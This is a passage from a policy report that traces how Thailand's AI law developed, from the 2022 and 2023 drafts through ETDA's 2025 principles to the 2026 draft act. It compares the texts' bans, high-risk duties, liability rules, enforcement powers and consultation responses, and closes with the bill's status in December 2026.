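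Tilleke & Gibbins adds that Thailand could introduce most of the supportive measures without new legislation. The case for an act therefore rested mainly on the duties, rights and enforcement powers.

#### Oversight and orders

ETDA proposed that its own AI Governance Center, apparently the advice clinic it had opened in 2022, act as overseer instead of a new regulator. The centre would advise organisations, support sandboxes and coordinate enforcement, so businesses would have sought help from the same body that might later act against them. The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance* reports plans for two committees, one to issue policies and frameworks and another to monitor risks.

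The enforcement agency and industry regulators could jointly order a company to stop providing or using prohibited or high-risk AI. If it refused, they could order the digital platform hosting the service to remove or block it. If that failed, or the service ran outside any platform, they could ask the digital ministry to have internet providers block access within Thailand. They could also enter premises and seize products containing prohibited AI. Penalties remained undecided, but Global Law Experts lists fines and loss of innovation support among the options, and Norton Rose Fulbright adds that using prohibited AI might become a crime.

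### Responses to the consultation

About 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, sent comments, and The Thaiger reports general support for the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation. But respondents doubted that industry regulators were ready to supervise AI, a serious concern because the law would leave the most important decisions to them.

Touchapon Kraisingkorn, who led AI work at the software company Amity, wanted prohibited and high-risk AI to be defined by objective criteria, such as the number of users and the potential damage. These criteria would have limited regulators' discretion without putting a fixed list in the act. He also asked for tiered duties that would be lighter for small firms, and for content labelling to start as a voluntary programme.

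Other experts thought the rules were too broad, raised privacy concerns and lacked safeguards for medium-risk uses (Tun-atiruj, 2025, *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns*). The 2022 decree had a middle category that required chatbots to identify themselves as AI. Nothing of that category seems to remain in the principles except labels on generated content and perhaps the right to notice.

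### Were the two drafts merged?

Norton Rose Fulbright writes that regulators held the hearing "to merge both texts". Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reported in the Bangkok Post article *An intelligent approach to AI governance* that the two drafts "will be combined to form the basis" of the law. At its May session, ETDA had instead spoken of revisiting and refining drafts modelled on the EU's framework. Its officials may have used both descriptions, because Leesa-nguansuk's article draws on an interview with Sak.

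Comparing the contents of the two drafts with those of the principles shows how they are related more reliably than the verbs used to describe the change. In the table, "neither" means that no available description of the early drafts includes a comparable rule.

| Draft principles (2025) | Closest earlier draft | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited and high-risk categories | Decree | Regulators write the lists, much as they would have listed systems for strict supervision under the promotion act |
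| Provider's risk management | Decree | Falling short is not automatically a violation |
| Representative for foreign providers | Decree | Limited to high-risk AI |
| Provider's incident reports | Decree, loosely | The decree had deployers report risks of national importance |
| Deployer's oversight and logs | Decree | Adds data quality, notice to affected people and a professional standard of care |
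| Labels on generated content | Decree | Possible criminal penalties for misuse |
| Human responsibility and legal effect of AI acts | Neither | New |
| Explanation and appeal | Neither | New |
| Text and data mining | Neither | New |
| Sandbox | Promotion act | Adds protection from penalties and reuse of personal data |
| ETDA as overseer | Promotion act | Gives its AI Governance Center a role in enforcement |
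| Stop orders | Both | The decree allowed suspension and the promotion act corrective orders |
| Blocking and seizure | Neither | New |

Most of the duties thus came from the decree, while the sandbox and ETDA's central role came from the promotion act. The rules on contracts, individual rights and copyright had no clear source in either draft.

Several of the drafts' main provisions also disappeared. Registration was central to both drafts, but no account of the principles mentions it. The accounts also don't mention the decree's four fixed bans, or the promotion act's minimum contract terms and compensation fund. The fund's absence matters because a rule that some human is always responsible does not help a victim identify that person.

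Leesa-nguansuk writes that both drafts sorted AI into prohibited, high-risk and general uses, which would have made them easy to combine. This classification fits the decree, but no detailed account of the promotion act describes a prohibited category. "Merged" fairly describes the drafts' aims but is misleading about their provisions, because ETDA kept some, rewrote others and started afresh on much of the rest.

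ETDA kept the European model's risk categories and based the data mining exception on the EU's approach. Its largest departure from that model was leaving the lists to regulators.

### What Prasert and his officials said

Officials made most of the public case for the principles. Wisit Wisitsora-at, the ministry's permanent secretary and most senior civil servant, said in June 2025 that the government was ready to support them. "We do not want this law to set up a barrier," he told the Bangkok Post. His support mattered within the ministry, but it was not a cabinet decision. Sak, who in November had predicted a wait of several years, now told Leesa-nguansuk that Thailand needed an AI law to deal with the technology's effects, but he did not explain the change.

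Prasert's published remarks from the same period were about ethics. Shortly before Bangkok hosted a UNESCO forum on the subject, he promised "AI governance policies that align with international standards" in a statement carried by the state-owned company National Telecom. He also said Thailand was not developing AI "to compete without conscience", according to a June 2025 news release from Thailand's National Security Council. ETDA's *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional AI Ethics Leader* (2025) reports that he reaffirmed Thailand's alignment with UNESCO's ethical framework at the forum.

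He did not discuss the draft law in any of these remarks. He promoted an AI Governance Practice Center, a regional training body set up with UNESCO, which is separate from the centre that was to oversee the law. His clearest recorded role in the legislation was chairing the June 2024 meeting. He may well have approved the principles privately, but there is little sign that he promoted them publicly.

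### The cabinet submission that apparently never happened

ETDA planned to submit the draft to the cabinet by the end of July 2025, according to Leesa-nguansuk, but it probably did not. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Comprehensive Policy* (2026) explains that the principles still awaited revision in March 2026, after which ETDA was to turn them into a draft act for another hearing. Digital Policy Alert's timeline also lists no cabinet step between the 2025 consultation and the next one, in July 2026. ETDA could have sent the cabinet a paper without public notice, but there is no sign that the cabinet approved anything.

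The government was still active on AI that summer. Its National AI Committee announced at least 25 billion baht (about $765 million) of public investment, according to MLex's *Thailand's AI board approves $765 million public investment to promote AI* (2025), whose summary does not mention the law. Acting prime ministers led the government for much of the summer, which may have delayed legislation. The committee was not a strong substitute for cabinet attention. Djitt Laowatana of the Thai Chamber of Commerce complained in Leesa-nguansuk's *New DES minister urged to prioritise AI* (2025) that it had met only twice under that government.

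Neither early draft appears to have been formally withdrawn. Both had stopped at public hearings, so the agencies could let them lapse without asking the cabinet or parliament to cancel them. Norton Rose Fulbright still described them as "on the table" after the 2025 hearing, but by March 2026 Tilleke & Gibbins called them the "first set" of draft legislation. When Chaichanok Chidchob succeeded Prasert in September 2025, the ministry had one set of principles to work from but had not yet published a single law in statutory form.

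## The 2026 draft act and what it kept from the early drafts

After Chaichanok Chidchob became minister in September 2025, ETDA stayed in charge of the AI law but made little visible progress until the following summer. It did run a working group on AI and copyright, and the software trade group BSA contributed to it, according to BSA's *Recommendations for the Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026).

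ETDA hosted an AI Governance Week in Bangkok on 29 June 2026. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reports that Chaichanok opened it by arguing that governance creates trust, which leads people to adopt AI. The government also announced that it would finalise a draft act, and ETDA proposed making its voluntary governance guidelines compulsory for state agencies.

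Chaichanok is more closely associated with another AI policy. In August he launched TH-AI Passport, a scheme to give up to 5 million people access to more than 30 commercial AI models, according to Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026). In his reported remarks at the two events, he did not discuss what the act should contain.

Sources disagree on when ETDA released the draft. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) gives 2 July, while Rajah & Tann Asia's *Thailand's Proposed AI Law* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert give 9 July. ETDA probably released the text on 2 July and opened the formal consultation a week later, because Tilleke & Gibbins' article is dated 2 July and mentions only an expected hearing of about 30 days, with no closing date. The consultation closed on 14 August.

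### Scope and foreign companies

The draft covers anything done with AI that affects people in Thailand, wherever it happens. It exempts personal and household use, university research with ethics approval, and research and development before a product's release. Royal decrees could add exemptions.

The 2026 draft act defines AI much as the OECD now does, but its definition applies only to systems built with "artificial intelligence techniques", which the draft does not define. The 2022 draft decree did list techniques, but so many that it covered much ordinary software. BSA wants ETDA to drop the phrase and use the OECD's wording, which would exclude conventional rule-based programs.

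Foreign providers would need a local coordinator or representative. Tilleke & Gibbins says this covers any foreign provider serving Thai users, but BSA, citing section 40, says it covers only high-risk systems. Some representatives would need full authority to act for the provider "without any limitation of liability", a phrase BSA wants removed.

### Banned, high-risk and licensed systems

Section 33 bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques and AI that causes widespread unfair discrimination by processing irrelevant data. The second ban resembles the EU's ban on social scoring, which partly concerns the use of data from unrelated contexts. A national committee could announce further bans, and BSA objects that the draft sets no criteria for them.

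A system is high-risk if a royal decree designates it as such because it affects national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. Under section 35, the agency supervising the field must also consider the designation necessary. So regulators would still propose the systems, as in the 2025 principles, but the list would need a decree.

The seven fields do not include employment or credit. A recruitment tool that wrongly rejected women could have been high-risk under the 2022 decree, but the 2026 draft's high-risk duties apparently would not apply to it, although the ban on broad discrimination might. BSA's proposal would cover more here, since it would treat AI as high-risk when it makes consequential decisions about hiring, credit, healthcare or housing.

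Providers of high-risk AI would have to make it fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator could issue guidelines in 13 areas, such as cybersecurity, bias prevention and complaint handling. Deployers would have to manage risks, follow the provider's instructions, put capable staff in charge, limit the damage from incidents, report unforeseen risks and keep logs for at least six months.

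A separate royal decree could require certain systems to be notified to the regulator, registered or licensed before use. The draft does not name these systems, so it is unclear how much of the 2022 decree's registration scheme would return.

### Labels on AI-generated content

Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video would have to embed machine-readable marks in the output. People would have to disclose the origin of AI-generated content they publish on certain subjects, including elections, national security, the credibility of investments, and the properties of food or drugs. Platforms would have to assess risks, offer a way to report content, check it, display labels and publish a yearly summary.

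Santirongyuth, Anurukwongkul and colleagues (2026), of Baker McKenzie, also list chatbots among the systems subject to transparency duties. Such a duty would apparently restore a rule from the 2022 decree that the 2025 principles seemed to have dropped.

### Contracts and data in Thailand

Sections 48 and 49 would let the committee set compulsory contract terms for companies that supply AI to government agencies or critical infrastructure. The terms could cover security, data processing and what happens after a contract ends. A required term would apply even if the contract left it out. Section 50 would also let the committee require some of these customers to use AI that processes data in Thailand.

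BSA wants all three sections deleted. It argues that security software works by comparing threats across customers worldwide, so keeping processing in Thailand could make hospitals and banks less safe. The argument is plausible for threat detection but weaker for a system that only analyses one agency's records. The rules might also complicate Chaichanok's own access scheme, in which the ministry offers models from more than 14 developers.

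### Liability

Section 62 makes parties jointly liable for damage arising from violations of the act, even if they were not negligent. Joint liability normally means a victim can claim the full amount from any one party. Tilleke & Gibbins lists three defences: force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control), the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order.

BSA counts only two defences, perhaps because of Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act of 2019. That act has a very similar liability rule with the same three defences, but it groups the first two in one item. ETDA may well have adapted that rule.

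BSA complains that the liability is uncapped and applies equally to low-risk and high-risk systems. However, few duties would apply to low-risk systems, which should limit companies' liability for them in practice. BSA's objection to joint liability is stronger. On its reading, a company could have to pay for damage its own conduct did not cause, so a cloud provider might pay for a customer's misuse. BSA would prefer each party to be liable only for its own faults, with protection for companies that follow recognised standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

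### Enforcement and oversight

The regulator could order a company to correct inadequate measures. It would need the minister's approval and a court order to suspend a service or recall a product. If a provider still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to order internet providers to block the system in Thailand. Under the 2025 principles, officials could have issued stop orders themselves.

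Fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht, or roughly $30,000 to $150,000. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A large foreign company would probably worry more about damages or blocking than about the fine, but 5 million baht could be serious for a Thai start-up.

It is less clear who the regulator would be. BSA calls it "the Office", a word in the official names of both ETDA and ONDE. ETDA seems more likely because it drafted the act, but Rajah & Tann Asia finds that the act does not clearly designate a single regulator and expects industry regulators to write much of the detail.

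Tilleke & Gibbins describes the committee as forthcoming, but Digital Policy Alert says the act would designate an existing one. Both could be right if the act gave the current National AI Committee a new legal basis.

### Support for AI businesses and the timetable

The draft includes a sandbox for testing AI in regulated industries and a system for sharing data through the state's Big Data Institute. Digital Policy Alert also lists provisions on reusing data. Companies that follow self-regulatory codes might have an advantage when applying for government investment support.

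The measures on launching AI products would take effect as soon as the government published the act. The rules on risk, supervision and serious incidents would follow 180 days later. BSA warns that this period could end before any decree identifies the high-risk systems, and asks for a transition period of 12 to 18 months after the detailed rules appear.

### The hospital example under the 2026 draft

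The foreign company whose X-ray tool missed a tumour would come under the act because the tool affected a patient in Thailand. If a royal decree had designated such tools as high-risk, the company would need a local coordinator, and both it and the hospital would have safety duties. The patient could claim from either without proving negligence, but would still have to show that a violation of the act led to the harm. That might be difficult if the cancer was found more than six months after the scan, because the hospital might no longer have the logs. If no decree covered the tool, the patient would probably have to rely on ordinary Thai law.

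### What came from the early drafts

Only the 2025 principles are documented as a source of the 2026 draft. ETDA had planned to turn the principles into an act, and Digital Policy Alert lists the consultations on the two texts as stages of one process. No published account traces a clause of the 2026 draft directly to the 2022 decree or the 2023 promotion act.

The 2026 draft resembles the early drafts in many ways, but several of the resemblances may come from the EU's AI Act. ETDA modelled the 2026 draft partly on that act, and ONDE had modelled the decree on the proposal for it. The last column of the table therefore shows whether the EU act has a similar rule. Where it does, a resemblance to an early Thai draft is weak evidence of copying.

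| 2026 draft act | Closest earlier Thai text | Main change | Similar rule in the EU AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in the law itself | Decree | Two named bans instead of four; the committee may add others | Yes |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Decree and principles | Designation depends on the field affected | Yes |
| Registration or licensing | Decree | A later decree chooses the systems; licensing is new | Registration only |
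| Labels and disclosure | Decree and principles | Detailed duties for platforms | Yes, but not for platforms |
| Local representative | Decree and principles | Possibly unlimited liability | Yes |
| Compulsory contract terms | Promotion act | For suppliers to the state and critical infrastructure | No |
| Sandbox | Promotion act and principles | For testing in regulated industries | Yes |
| Data sharing | Promotion act | Runs through the Big Data Institute | No |
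| Suspension and blocking | Principles | Requires a court order | Suspension and recall |
| Strict liability | None | Replaces the principles' standard of care | No |
| Processing data in Thailand | None | New | No |

The contract terms and data sharing are the provisions most likely to have come from the promotion act, because the EU act has no close equivalent. The link is still uncertain. The 2023 contract terms were meant to help start-ups and prevent unfair clauses, while the new ones mainly protect the state and critical infrastructure. ETDA could also have taken the idea from Thai consumer law, which already requires certain terms in the contracts of "contract-controlled businesses".

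Registration in the new draft has more than one source. The decree made it a condition for offering any high-risk system, and the EU act also requires providers to register most such systems. But the choice between notification, registration and licensing looks more like the one in Thailand's existing decrees on digital platforms and digital identity services. The promotion act's voluntary registration does not appear in accounts of the new draft.

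ETDA also abandoned parts of its own principles by putting bans back into the law and replacing liability for negligence with strict liability. The accounts of the draft do not mention the proposed rights to an explanation and an appeal, the rules on contracts made by AI, or the copyright exception for data mining. ETDA may have left the copyright exception to its working group.

The promotion act's compensation fund has not returned, but joint liability would help some of the same victims. A victim who knew which companies were involved, but not which had made the mistake, could claim from any that were liable. Joint liability would not help a victim who could identify none of the companies.

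### Calls to use existing law first

BSA supports a risk-based law but opposes the new liability rule, arguing that Thai civil law already provides compensation based on fault. It also argues that data protection and cybersecurity laws already cover much of what the compulsory contracts would regulate.

Pachara Naripthaphan, a board member of Thailand's Securities and Exchange Commission, argued more broadly for relying on existing law in September, after the consultation had closed. PostToday's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026) reports his view that Thailand should set a risk-based framework but need not rush into a strict European-style law, and that existing laws could deal with immediate problems such as fraud using cloned voices and discrimination in hiring. He recommended studying a law's effects before drafting it, and pointed to Singapore's practical guidelines as a model.

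Existing law is probably enough to prosecute a fraudster who uses a cloned voice, since fraud is a crime whatever the tool. It is less adequate for preventing harm, the gap that Kowpatanakit and Bunaramrueang identified in 2024. A rejected job applicant may never learn that an AI system treated her unfairly, so a law that depends on her complaint may not correct the system.

Rajah & Tann Asia raises the more practical concern that the draft gives little guidance on which preventive measures are adequate or how officials would assess them. Critics had made the same complaint about the "appropriate measures" in the 2022 decree.

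### Position in December 2026

The draft has almost certainly not reached parliament. ETDA must first review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the text. The ministry would then ask the cabinet to approve it in principle. After that, the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, would examine the draft before it went to parliament.

On 20 October the cabinet reviewed 39 bills it had already approved, according to bangkokbiznews' *ครม.รับทราบสถานะ ‘ร่างกฎหมาย‘ 39 ฉบับ ดันผ่านสภาแก้ปัญหาเศรษฐกิจ* (2026). Five were with the Council of State, none of them an AI act. The article names only some of the 32 bills in parliament, but an AI act is unlikely to be among the others. In mid-November ETDA was still promoting its draft and planning a governance sandbox, according to PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026).

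ETDA also has other priorities. In August it announced four areas of work for 2027: digital identity, AI governance in practice, help for small businesses and the supervision of platforms. SpringNews' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026) describes the AI work as impact assessments, risk testing and training, all of which ETDA can do without a new act.

Two bills already in the House of Representatives could affect the draft. One covers liability for defective products and might overlap with the AI liability rule if the bill applies to software. The other is a new Electronic Transactions Act, which could replace the 2001 law under which ONDE drafted its decree.

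In July, Rajah & Tann Asia reported a general expectation that the AI act would take six to 24 months to become law. Six months would mean January 2027, which is no longer realistic, and 24 months would mean July 2028, after the national AI plan's 2027 deadline.
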